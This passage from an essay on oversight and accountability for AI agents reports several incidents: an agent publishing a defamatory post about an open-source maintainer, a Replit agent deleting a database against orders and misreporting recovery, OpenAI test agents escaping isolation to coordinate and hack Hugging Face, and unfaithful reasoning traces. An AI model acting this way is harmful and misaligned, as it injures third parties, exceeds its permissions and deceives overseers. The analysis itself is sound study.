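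Part of Wilson and colleagues' argument concerns the loop metaphor. When a person controls a robot remotely, information flows from its sensors to the person, whose instructions flow back to the machine. They say that deployed decision systems have no such return path. This is less convincing for AI agents, which act, read the result and choose another act, forming a loop that a person could join. But the main charge doesn't depend on the metaphor. Passi and Singh note that when OpenAI introduced an agent in ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control". Whether a user was in control depended on what she could see, when she could intervene and whether her intervention would have any effect.

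Wilson and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together performed worse than whichever was better alone. Combinations did worse on decisions and better on creative tasks. Combining the two reduced performance when the AI was better than the people, and improved it otherwise. This supports Green's doubt about routine review, especially as models improve. However, as Hill points out, a combination that does worse than the AI alone may still do better than people alone.

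Accuracy is one reason to ask a person. Another is that some decisions are theirs to make, even if they make them badly. A classifier may be much better than Ana at recognising a dangerous command, but it has no right to spend her money. This is a good argument for asking her about choices such as whether Friday is worth another $850, but not for showing her 50 technical commands.

### Making oversight effective

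The Dagstuhl framework responds to these criticisms by judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity, and a person's presence alone does not make it effective. They also divide the work among people with different powers. A radiologist corrects a faulty report on one patient, developers look for patterns of error over weeks and retrain the model, and a compliance officer ensures that the hospital meets its legal duties. This division helps avoid the moral crumple zone, because the radiologist can't retrain the model and shouldn't have to answer for its design.

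Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template revealed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This shows that the template can expose a badly designed arrangement, but not that organisations which use it cause less harm, so Green's demand for evidence is still unmet. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that compliance is hard to test and that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made up of several agents.

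*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes doing more of the oversight before the agent starts. The principal writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the purposes of the task, the limits of the agent's authority, the considerations that should guide it in unclear cases, and when it must hand a decision back. After each run, she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

The head of a research group might let an agent handle her email and decline meetings. Each refusal is reasonable, because the time is taken or the subject is minor. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the agent turns away mostly students who need supervision. If the agent had asked her about each meeting, she might have approved every refusal without noticing the pattern. When she reviews the whole week, she can see the pattern and add a rule that protects time for students.

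Writing instructions in advance is hard, though. The biologists whom Passi and Singh observed argued over how much method to put in a prompt. The agent did slightly worse with few instructions and had more room to make wrong assumptions, but by writing many, the scientists risked doing the difficult part of the task themselves. A user who has to foresee every mistake gains little from delegating. Even on the anticipatory account, a principal without support will fail in practice, and the agenda and its inspections can turn into "oversight theatre", in which people complete the documents and nothing else changes.

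Its strongest answer to Green is that organisations should postpone high-risk uses of agents if they cannot make oversight work. To be ready, a system must let the principal express her reasons and not just a list of rules, produce records she can realistically inspect, and reliably apply her revisions. If companies followed this advice, they could no longer use oversight as an excuse for deploying a flawed system. But a company that wants to deploy has a strong incentive to declare its system ready, so somebody independent would have to decide whether it is.

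### Where to put the checkpoints

A checkpoint is a pause for review before an act takes effect. The evidence on approval requests suggests that checkpoints should be rare, and they are best kept for acts that are hard to reverse or that affect someone else. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who uses auto mode for all his own coding. When Claude Code reviews other teams' code on his behalf, he switches out of auto mode and checks each review before it goes out. This is a vendor's account of a satisfied customer, but Kai's distinction between his own coding and reviews sent to others is sensible.

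Applied to Ana's flight, the rule might work like this:

| Step | If it goes wrong | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Search flights and read fare rules | Nothing outside the agent has changed | None |
| Hold a Friday seat free of charge | The hold expires | None |
| Exchange Ana's ticket | Ana loses money, and perhaps her old seat | Ana approves, using the airline's own figures |
| Cancel Ben's ticket | Ben loses his seat | The airline refuses unless Ben approves |

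The type of command is a poor guide to when human approval is needed. The same instruction can delete a temporary file or a company's only customer database. Huang mentions an Amazon coding tool that chose to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment and caused a 13-hour outage. Deleting things is routine in software development, so the importance of that environment should have triggered a pause.

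A checkpoint for each serious act can still miss harm that builds up from minor acts. Huang imagines a record with 47 approvals that doesn't show where they lead, and favours asking users to approve the intended outcome before work begins. Google DeepMind researchers, whose proposal Huang describes, would go further and assign a task only if software can verify its outcome. That rule would suit Ana, who wants a seat on Friday for at most $200 extra, with nobody else's booking changed. It would not have caught the laboratory agent's shortcut, because that agent passed the team's automatic check of the outcome.

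There is also no direct evidence that people remain attentive when checkpoints are rare. Passi and Singh warn that reliable agents can be harder to oversee because their users become complacent. If nearly every request deserves approval, people may approve by habit even if they see only one a week. Fresh testers managed only 17%, which is a reason not to rely on a checkpoint alone. A spending limit, a backup or a delay before a cancellation becomes final still offers protection when the approver makes a mistake.

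Elish's objection also still applies when the person who approves an action has less control than the company that designs the approval request. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials and inspect its records, and give those people time and training. Without these powers, an approver mainly serves as the person named as responsible after an incident.

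Ben's difficulty is different, because Ana's agent would normally send its requests only to Ana, who can't consent for him. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* recognises that people outside the arrangement need the standing and resources to challenge what an agent did, and that better records alone won't provide either. If the airline doesn't ask Ben before it cancels his ticket, he can only object afterwards.

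## Giving an account of what an AI agent did

Suppose Ben learns at check-in that he has no seat. The airline can tell him that a request from Ana's login cancelled his booking, but he still doesn't know why. Somebody has to identify the program that sent the request, find the person or organisation behind it, save the records, and work out why the program cancelled two tickets when Ana had asked about one. Whoever answers for the program must then justify the cancellation or admit it was wrong, and take Ben's questions.

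### Why a trace is not yet an account

The trace of Ana's agent might show that it opened the fare rules at 14:02, sent a cancellation for two passengers at 14:03 and received a confirmation. This is good evidence of what happened, but it doesn't show why the agent went ahead despite the second name, and Ben can't question a list of events.

Cranefield and Oren point out in their survey of the literature that the word "account" has long had two meanings. The steward of an estate kept financial accounts, which an auditor checked against clear standards. Elected officials in ancient Athens, by contrast, had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year and win its confidence, and people could disagree about what counted as a good justification. A trace is like the steward's books. If the company that supplies Ana's agent explains why it built an agent that could cancel a stranger's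 ticket, its explanation is more like the officials' justification. A forum needs both, because a trace doesn't justify what the agent did and the company's explanation may be false.

Even as evidence, a trace is limited to what somebody chose to record. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance specialists and analysed a survey of 370 executives. They distinguish logs, which record an agent's inputs and outputs, from decision traces, which also include its tool calls and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. Their interviewees also wanted to know which user the agent was working for and what permissions it had at the time.

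Company agents often run with all the access of the employee who created them. An interviewee who works in healthcare described how a colleague without access to patient records could obtain them by using an agent built by someone with access. A log that named only the agent would show an authorised program opening a file. An investigator would need to know who had asked for the file to see that anything was wrong.

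In the survey, 76.1% of the executives rated audit trails as critical or highly critical. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and so benefits from such demand. The survey also measured only what executives want and did not test whether audit trails help anyone establish the truth.

People who ask for an account need different things from the same trace:

| Who asks | What they want to know | What they need |
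|---|---|---|
| Ana, the user | What the agent did for her, what it cost and what she can still undo | A short list of completed changes, taken from the airline's records and not from the agent's summary |
| An auditor | Whether the agent keeps to its authority, and whether this error is part of a pattern | Complete traces from many runs, protected against alteration, with the model version, instructions and permissions in force, and access to the staff who chose them |
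| Ben, the third party | Who cancelled his ticket, by what right, and who will put it right | The name of someone who must answer, and the part of the trace that concerns him, in plain language |

Ben shouldn't receive the whole trace, because it may contain Ana's card details and private messages, and he would have to search it for the one line about his ticket. An auditor can examine the full trace in confidence and give him the relevant findings.

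### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement. According to Willison (2026), the proposal was clearly AI-generated and Shambaugh closed it. The account, which belonged to an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. The post was about 1,100 words long and, according to Shambaugh, included invented facts.

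The project requires a person to be involved in any new code contribution. Shambaugh had also set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to do it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog.

Shambaugh knew which account had attacked him, but not who ran it. He could examine only what the agent had done in public. He plotted the account's GitHub activity, using a method sent to him by a reader, Robert Lehmann, and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours into this period. The round-the-clock activity is good evidence that software was doing the work, but the operator could still have told it to retaliate.

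The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. By this account, the operator's messages to the agent were five to ten words long, and when the agent reported other people's comments, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. After the attack drew complaints, the operator told the agent to act more professionally but left it running for six more days.

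Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval at 75%. He gives 20% to the operator having directed or approved it, and 5% to a person having pretended to be an agent. The evidence includes the speed of the writing and the apostrophes, which are straight in the agent's posts and curly in the operator's. As the target of the attack, Shambaugh isn't a neutral investigator, but he also sets out the evidence against his preferred explanation. He notes that the operator's statement may be made up and that there are no logs of the agent's activity beyond its actions on GitHub.

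OpenClaw agents have a "soul document", a plain text file that describes the agent's personality and can be edited by both the operator and the agent. Rathbun's described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. The operator was careless or worse if they wrote those lines, and failed to supervise the agent if it added them itself. A dated history of the file would have been especially useful in settling which happened, but none was available, and the operator could not say when some of the most aggressive lines had appeared.

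The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut down the agent, and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. Both requests make sense, because the agent could be stopped without deleting its history, and deleting that history would have removed most of the evidence he had.

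A related episode turned out much better. The news site Ars Technica covered the story with AI-invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh. It withdrew the article and admitted what had happened, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh regards this as the system working. Readers knew which publication had printed the false quotations, and it had a reputation to lose. The operator of MJ Rathbun also offered an explanation, but nobody could verify the operator's identity, and Shambaugh found the apology half-hearted.

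### Tracing an agent to a legal principal

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* argues that only attribution gives a victim like Shambaugh a legal remedy. Attribution means investigators can reliably connect an act to an agent, and the agent to a specific person or organisation with legal responsibility for it. The paper compares this with public scrutiny, reputation scores and constraints that block harmful acts in advance. These are useful, but someone can watch an anonymous agent "in perfect detail and still have no defendant".

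Most of the industry wants to achieve this by making every agent identifiable. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* instead describes a Chinese national system, planned for launch in the third quarter of 2026, that hides the owner's name from businesses but lets a legal authority find it. For an individual owner, it works as follows:

1. The owner proves her identity once to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry sends a reference number to another public body, the State Information Center, without her name.
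2. She links her agent to this reference. The Center records the agent's public key and issues a credential confirming that the agent belongs to a verified person.
3. When the agent uses a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof based on the credential. The service keeps this proof but does not learn her name.
4. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority can compel the Center to hand over the reference number. It must then separately compel the ministry to reveal whose number it is.

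Neither body can identify the owner alone, so a thief or a curious employee at one of them would get only half of the information needed. This protects the owner much less against the state, which controls both bodies. The software does not stop an improper request that both bodies accept, and the system does not tell the owner that an authority has identified her. Each body can log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the two logs into a complete record of a search.

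The paper states these limits openly, although several of its authors work for organisations involved in running the system. It was written before the launch and reports no results from actual use.

In Shambaugh's case, the scheme would have worked only if GitHub had demanded the credential and a legal authority had agreed to act. He could not have looked up the operator himself. Registration is voluntary, so an owner can leave an agent unlinked and still use it wherever nobody asks for proof. The paper suggests that a person who never links an agent is not responsible for it. That can't be right as a general rule, because it would let the most careless owners avoid responsibility by not registering.

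Even a successful search can lead to the wrong person. Someone may pay or pressure a stranger to register an agent, and the records will then identify the stranger instead of the person behind the agent. Investigators also can't distinguish sub-agents from a parent whose key they share, so they could find the owner but not the program that went wrong. The delegation credentials discussed earlier would help if each sub-agent had its own. The owner's name would be enough for Ben to start a complaint, but an engineer who wants to prevent another cancellation has to know which program sent the first one and why.

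### Asking the agent why

The obvious way to find out why an agent did something is to ask it. The answer will usually be fluent and may even include a confession.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin told a Replit agent to make no changes, but it deleted his database. The agent wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. When he asked what had happened, it admitted the deletion and gave panic as the reason.

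Lemkin tested the agent's statement about the data by restoring it, but he had no similar way to test its claim that it had panicked. People who have made a terrible mistake often say they panicked, and a model trained on human writing can produce the same sentence whatever led to the deletion. When someone asks an agent to explain an earlier act, it writes a new answer from the text then available to it. If part of the record is missing, it may fill the gap with a plausible guess.

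MJ Rathbun's later comments had the same weakness. In one, the agent wrote that its operator had told it to stop wasting time on arguments, but named itself as that operator. Shambaugh sensibly gave the comment little weight.

The reasoning a model writes before it acts can look complete yet omit what tipped its decision, so it may be weaker evidence than one would expect. Elsayed and Jones's interviewees valued decision traces because these are supposed to show the steps by which an agent reached its decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, and looked at the cases in which the hint changed a model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now well out of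 date, so these figures are a poor guide to how often current agents leave something out.

A model's stated reasons also depend on its training and instructions. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) further trained three fairly small open models on everyday rules about fairness and cheating. One version of each model learned the ordinary rules, while another learned reversed rules that favoured self-interest. The researchers then gave the models 100 dilemmas, such as whether to reveal that a company had favoured an unqualified candidate, and asked them to choose an action and justify it.

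The researchers sorted the justifications by type. Without special instructions, the original LLaMA model appealed to safety rules in 40% of its answers and to moral principles in another 40%. After training on the reversed rules, it appealed to self-interest in 85%. When instructed to be honest and fair, the retrained model appealed to moral principles in every answer. Given the opposite instruction, the original model appealed to self-interest in 85%. Each percentage is based on only 20 answers, classified by hand, so 85% means 17 answers. The effect varied between models. Under neutral instructions, Qwen still gave mostly moral reasons after the reversed training, and many of Pixtral's answers were incoherent.

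In one example, the retrained LLaMA model had to report on executives who had interfered in a decision. It chose to state that the investigation had found no problems, and explained that this would preserve confidentiality and protect the company's reputation. The original model chose to reveal the interference. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a clear, consistent justification for a harmful act is harder to challenge than a muddled one. The retrained models scored highest for how explicitly they stated and followed a position.

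Nguyen and colleagues recognise that such reasons may not reflect what happened inside the model. They still want auditors to use them, because a forum judges the explanation it receives and cannot observe the process behind it. This is reasonable for an auditor who wants to learn how training has changed a model across hundreds of answers, but less convincing after a particular accident. A court can't read a driver's mind, but it can check his explanation against the skid marks and doesn't have to accept it.

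Investigators can run an AI agent again from the same point, change one thing and see whether it acts differently, which they can't do with a driver. If Ana's agent cancels both tickets in 19 of 20 runs when the booking page has a single "cancel all" button, but in none when each passenger has a separate button, the page design is a likely cause. Such a result is much better evidence than anything the agent writes about its motives. The test requires the supplier to have kept, or be able to reproduce, the model version, the instructions and the pages the agent saw.

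### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, published its own investigation on 26 August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored rather than steal the answers.

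Investigators can count messages and match them to agents, but they have to infer a motive from what the agents wrote and did. METR's wording was suitably cautious, given the research on stated reasons. Such caution makes sense even when hundreds of agents write similar things, because they may share the same training and can copy from one another.

There was also too much to read. A person who spent 30 seconds on each of 70,000 items would need almost 600 hours. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the investigators, wrote that they had to rely on other AI models to analyse the records. He said the results were often wrong or overconfident, or missed key details (Fortune, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Even with a complete trace, then, people may need another AI system to establish what happened, and they also have to check that system's work.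 Investigators could reduce the problem by checking a random sample of the AI analysis by hand and reading the original messages behind every important conclusion.

METR's investigation is clearly better than a company's account of itself. But the agents ran in OpenAI's own test, so outsiders depended on the company for much of the evidence. An investigator in this position needs a right to the original records, freedom to decide what to examine, and permission to publish criticism. A right to question staff is just as important, because the agents' messages can't show why OpenAI believed the agents were isolated.

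METR also filled only part of a forum's role, as Bovens defines it. It could judge the agents' conduct and damage OpenAI's reputation by publishing, but it could not order a change or compensate Hugging Face. It worked more like an expert witness, whose findings a regulator or court could use.

### Legal rights to an explanation

EU data-protection law gives people the right to demand an explanation of some automated decisions, with "meaningful information about the logic involved". In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment to rate her a poor credit risk, and she asked how it worked.

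The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the company had to explain which of her data it had used and how, in a form she could understand. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might help to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is similar to rerunning an agent with one thing changed. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

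This right applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions in which a person took part. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article covers most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, but only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

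Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law that postponed the Act's duties for these high-risk systems to December 2027 appears not to have changed this date, because those duties are in Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The postponed duties include keeping logs, so a deployer may already owe an explanation but not yet have to keep the records that would support one.

Neither right is likely to help Ben. Rebooking flights is not on the Act's list, and if Ana was using the agent for a private trip, data-protection law doesn't give her the duties it gives a company. The airline could reply that it made no decision about Ben and only carried out a request. He can ask the airline for the data it holds on him, which should include the cancellation, and he can complain under his contract. But he will learn why the agent did it only if Ana or the agent's supplier is willing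 to tell him.

### Agents that give and demand accounts

Cranefield and Oren propose that programs give accounts to one another, which would automate part of this process. Ana's agent might query the airline's agent about why a fare had risen, receive a reason, challenge it and pass the result on to her. The airline's agent could also cite circumstances beyond its control.

Machines could do this faster and on a larger scale than people can. An agent that handles thousands of bookings could query every unexpected cancellation within seconds, while the airline might still be able to reverse it. In Ben's case, the query could reveal the missing permission while his seat was still free.

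Kun objects that there is no accountability without a sanction. A fine has no effect on a program that owns nothing, and the program has no career to lose. MJ Rathbun raised a similar point in its comment about its operator. It wrote that a boss can correct, retrain or dismiss a human subordinate, and asked what an operator can do to an agent except add a note to its instructions.

An operator can also revoke an agent's credentials, replace its model or switch it off. Such penalties will make the agent work harder, as Cranefield and Oren expect, only if its designer has made it respond to them, and a language model that follows instructions may not respond in this way. An agent that does respond can avoid a penalty by performing better or by giving a more flattering account of what it did. Human officials face the same temptation, which is why auditors don't let them keep the only financial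 records.

Cranefield and Oren also mention that people who expect to answer for their decisions can become too cautious. They think rational software need not share this weakness. That may be true of agents that calculate the value of each option, but it is uncertain for models trained on human writing.

Exchanges between agents are therefore most useful for finding errors early and for showing people where to look. They can't replace a person or company that stands to lose something. MJ Rathbun is no longer active on GitHub, but its operator came forward only anonymously, so Shambaugh still had nobody he could sue.

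## Who is responsible when no person chose the act

Suppose Ben does get a full and accurate account of how he lost his seat, and it shows that nobody chose to cancel his ticket. The engineers who built Ana's agent never meant it to touch other people's tickets, and it had changed thousands of bookings without doing so. Ben may wonder whether anybody is to blame, but he will certainly want to know who owes him the $750 he spent on a replacement. The law can often settle that without assigning blame.

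### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines which learn will cause harms for which nobody can fairly take responsibility. In one of his examples, an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent the delay, because the lift has changed its own settings since it was installed.

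Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He thought it seemed unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer, because neither controlled the decision, and pointless to blame the aircraft, because it cannot suffer punishment.

The argument has four premises:

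1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. When a learning machine does something that nobody chose, no person had that control or foresight.
3. The machine can't deserve blame either.
4. Somebody ought to be to blame.

The first three premises imply that nobody deserves blame. This is often not a problem, contrary to the fourth premise. Matthias himself describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes a driver whose wheel comes off although she drives responsibly and has the car checked regularly. She is blameless if she could not have foreseen it, and few people would say that this leaves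 a gap in morality.

Matthias thinks learning machines are different because society increasingly depends on them, so such cases will become common. That is a good reason to worry about who pays for the harm, but a weaker reason to think somebody must deserve blame each time.

### The decision to use the machine

The most obvious reply is that somebody decided to use the machine. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) trace this reply to the philosophers Johannes Himmelreich and Deborah Johnson. Even if nobody could have predicted the particular harm, the people who deployed the system knew it was unpredictable and could have chosen not to use it for the task.

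Matthias half concedes this in a footnote, where he writes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He calls this "a different point". But if nobody could have predicted a particular act, we should look for fault in the decision to sell or deploy the machine. Someone who owns a dog that bites can't know when it will bite, but she is still at fault if she leaves the gate open.

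The usual objection, which Vallor and Vierkant attribute to the philosopher Daniel Tigard, is that unpredictable machines are becoming more useful and, on the whole, safer, so refusing to use them would lose a great deal of good. That may be true, but it shows only that deploying a machine can be justified, not that nobody controlled the decision. If a company had good reasons to release an agent, tested it and limited its access, but it still caused a rare harm, the company resembles the driver who lost a wheel. If the company skipped those precautions, it deserves blame for skipping them.

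Ben's case looks like the latter. The engineers could have predicted that an agent with access to several passengers' bookings would sometimes select too many of them, even though they could not have predicted that it would cancel his ticket at 14:03 on a particular day.

Medicine provides harder cases. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* borrows Holly Smith's term "benighting act" for an act by which someone culpably makes herself ignorant. A hospital that adopts an opaque diagnostic program gives up some insight into the reasons for its diagnoses. A hospital that rejects the program keeps human bias and error. The article concludes that either choice leaves the hospital culpably ignorant of something. "Culpably" seems too strong. If every option involves some ignorance, and the hospital carefully picks the one that harms the fewest patients, it has done nothing wrong.

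### Taking responsibility by role

People can also become responsible by accepting a role. A dog's owner answers for the dog because she chose to take it on, a comparison Vallor and Vierkant credit to Tigard. Similarly, before releasing an AI agent, a company could name the manager who will answer for the agent's errors. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener goes further, suggesting that people can take responsibility for harm after it happens, even if they are not conventionally to blame for it.

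This would give Ben somebody to question, and perhaps an apology, but it can't make an innocent person guilty. *The Testimony Gap* (2025) includes two dangers in the responsibility gap: AI may prevent people from attributing responsibility to anyone, or it may lead them to hold individuals responsible for things outside their control. A junior employee with no say in the agent's design would be in Elish's moral crumple zone, so the company should appoint a manager who can change the agent or withdraw it.

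### Human control has never been complete

The premise about control can also be too strict. If responsibility required full knowledge and control of one's own behaviour, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything. Vallor and Vierkant point to psychological research suggesting that hunger, tiredness, stereotypes and other influences affect people's decisions without their noticing, and that people often sincerely give false reasons for what they did. They acknowledge that researchers dispute how well such findings replicate.

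They prefer an account that draws on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who justify holding people responsible partly by what it achieves. Suppose a driver forgets to check her mirror and knocks a cyclist over. She didn't choose to forget, but blaming her can still be justified, because people who have to face someone they've hurt, explain themselves and apologise tend to become more careful. On this view, it makes sense to hold people responsible for what an AI agent did if the practice makes people better at building and using agents.

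In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard argues against Matthias that technology creates no special gap. He thinks people already hold one another responsible in many flexible ways and can demand that a machine do better in future. Vallor and Vierkant agree with much of this but find it too optimistic. Blame improves people because they are vulnerable to one another. The driver can feel guilty, and the cyclist can refuse to forgive her. Software is not vulnerable in this way, and the people behind it often aren't either, because large organisations separate them from anyone their decisions hurt. Ben can write to a support address, but the engineer who decided how the agent selects passengers may never hear about him.

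Vallor and Vierkant call this the "vulnerability gap". It is a better diagnosis than Matthias's because it explains why victims can feel that nobody is responsible even when a company plainly made a bad decision, and why money may not be enough. In their example, an autonomous car drives through a crowded homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam, and a fine on the company would not satisfy the victims. Companies could narrow the gap somewhat by making the people who design agents read and answer complaints.

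Large organisations raise another difficulty, the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that no individual's part seems to justify much blame. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the AI responsibility gap is either this old problem or a question about whether groups can be responsible as groups. Porter and colleagues accept that institutions can be morally responsible, although they think this responsibility ultimately comes down to the people in them. If so, Ben can blame the supplier for releasing an agent without a check on passenger names, and leave the supplier to work out which of its staff should have insisted on one.

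### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove what Matthias only argued. Their theorem concerns groups of people and AI agents that influence one another, which they call human-agent collectives. It relies on a few definitions:

- **Mixed loop.** Draw an arrow from each member of the group to every member its output can influence. A mixed loop is a path of arrows that returns to where it started and includes at least one person and one AI agent.
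- **Executive autonomy.** This is the probability that an AI agent's action falls outside what its human supervisor would approve.
- **Epistemic autonomy.** This measures how independent the agent's beliefs are of its supervisor's. It is 0 if the supervisor's beliefs completely determine the agent's, and 1 if they reveal nothing about them.
- **Compound autonomy.** Multiply the two figures. An agent with 0.9 for each has a compound autonomy of 0.81. The theorem uses the lowest value among the AI agents in mixed loops.

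Tibebu and Shemtaga then set four conditions for assigning shares of responsibility for an outcome:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Only members who had a causal effect on the outcome get a share |
| Foreseeability Bound | No member's share is larger than the probability, given what that member did and knew, that this kind of outcome would follow |
| Non-Vacuity | At least one member's share is more than trivial |
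| Completeness | The shares add up to 1, so that no responsibility is left over |

The proof is short once one accepts an earlier step. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in a mixed loop can predict an outcome that emerges from it with a probability above 1 minus the compound autonomy, because everyone's prediction has to pass through an AI agent that is partly unpredictable. By the Foreseeability Bound, nobody's share of responsibility can exceed that figure either. In a loop with *k* members, the shares therefore add up to at most *k* × (1 − compound autonomy). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if

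compound autonomy > 1 − 1/*k*,

where *k* is the size of the smallest mixed loop. The figure on the right is the Accountability Horizon.

Suppose Ana instructs her AI agent, which negotiates with the airline's AI agent. A clerk watches the airline's agent and emails Ana, who then sends her own agent new instructions. This loop has four members, so the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. If each AI agent has a compound autonomy of 0.81, no member can have a share above 0.19. The four shares then add up to at most 0.76, so at least 24% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. If the agents' epistemic autonomy falls from 0.9 to 0.8, their compound autonomy is 0.72. Each member can then have a share of up to 0.28, and because four such shares add up to 1.12, all of the responsibility can be assigned.

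Tibebu and Shemtaga illustrate a system near the limit with an invented trading firm of ten people and eight AI agents. Its smallest mixed loop has three members, so its threshold is about 0.667, and its compound autonomy is 0.621. If its autonomy rises to 0.7, a tenth of the responsibility has no owner. They also tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups, and all behaved as predicted, but they note that this shows only that the model is internally consistent. They haven't measured the autonomy of any real system.

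The result depends on the Foreseeability Bound combined with Completeness, and the bound is hard to accept. Suppose a driver runs a red light late at night, when the chance of hitting anyone is 1%, and kills a cyclist. Under the bound, she is at most 1% responsible. The cyclist had no reason to expect the collision either, so nearly all the responsibility for an ordinary road death belongs to nobody, even though no AI was involved. When people assign blame, they instead ask whether the driver should have taken the risk.

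Tibebu and Shemtaga base the bound partly on proportional causation, the idea in tort law that liability should match the probability that the defendant caused the harm. But that probability concerns what has already happened. This driver certainly caused the death, however unlikely a death was when she set off.

The driver example also casts doubt on the other half of their claim, that a legitimate way to share out responsibility always exists below the threshold. Their argument sets a maximum for each member's foresight but no minimum. If everyone's foresight is 0.01, the shares can't add up to 1 at any level of autonomy. The proof therefore has to assume that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1.

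Attributability is also a problem. The proof gives no share to anyone outside the loop, on the ground that outsiders can't affect what emerges from it. That may be true of a bystander, but it is false of the company that trained Ana's agent and chose how it would behave. The model therefore leaves out the decision to build and deploy the system, which is the basis for blame in the strongest reply to Matthias.

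Even below the threshold, the model may assign responsibility to software. One of Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples is a hospital loop with one physician and two AI agents. Its compound autonomy is 0.175, far below the threshold of 0.667, so they count the hospital as governable. Yet the physician's share of responsibility can't exceed 82.5%, which leaves at least 17.5% to the AI agents. If software can't be responsible for anything, there is a responsibility gap well below the Accountability Horizon.

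The theorem is still useful as a warning that nobody can insist both that all responsibility belongs to individuals and that no individual's share exceeds her foresight. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions instead, and they mention joint and several liability as a legal precedent. Under that rule, each of several wrongdoers who together cause an indivisible harm can owe the victim the whole sum. The victim collects it from whichever of them can pay, and the wrongdoers work out their shares among themselves.

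### Employers and their employees

Courts have to decide who bears a loss even when blame is unclear. One of the oldest rules they use is vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong, however carefully the employer chose and supervised him. An English court asks whether the relationship was one of employment, or close to it, and whether the wrong was so closely connected with the work that the employee can fairly be said to have committed it on the job. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court applied this test and held that Morrisons, a supermarket chain, did not have to pay after an employee published his colleagues' payroll data, because he had been pursuing a personal vendetta.

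Vicarious liability doesn't fit AI agents because it requires an employee who has committed a legal wrong, and software has no legal duties to breach. The reason for the rule fits much better, since a business that profits from having work done should bear the typical risks of that work and shouldn't escape them by replacing a clerk with a program. A court or legislature could apply the rule to AI agents by asking whether a human employee who did the same thing would have committed a wrong.

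It would then have to decide who counts as the employer. In a 1946 English case, a harbour authority had hired out a crane and its driver, who negligently injured someone. The hirer told the driver which cargo to move, but the authority remained liable because it controlled how he worked the crane. Ana likewise told her agent where she wanted to go, while the supplier determined how it would get her there. The comparison suggests that the supplier is the employer. It would suggest the deployer instead if a company had configured the agent, chosen its tools and used it with its own customers.

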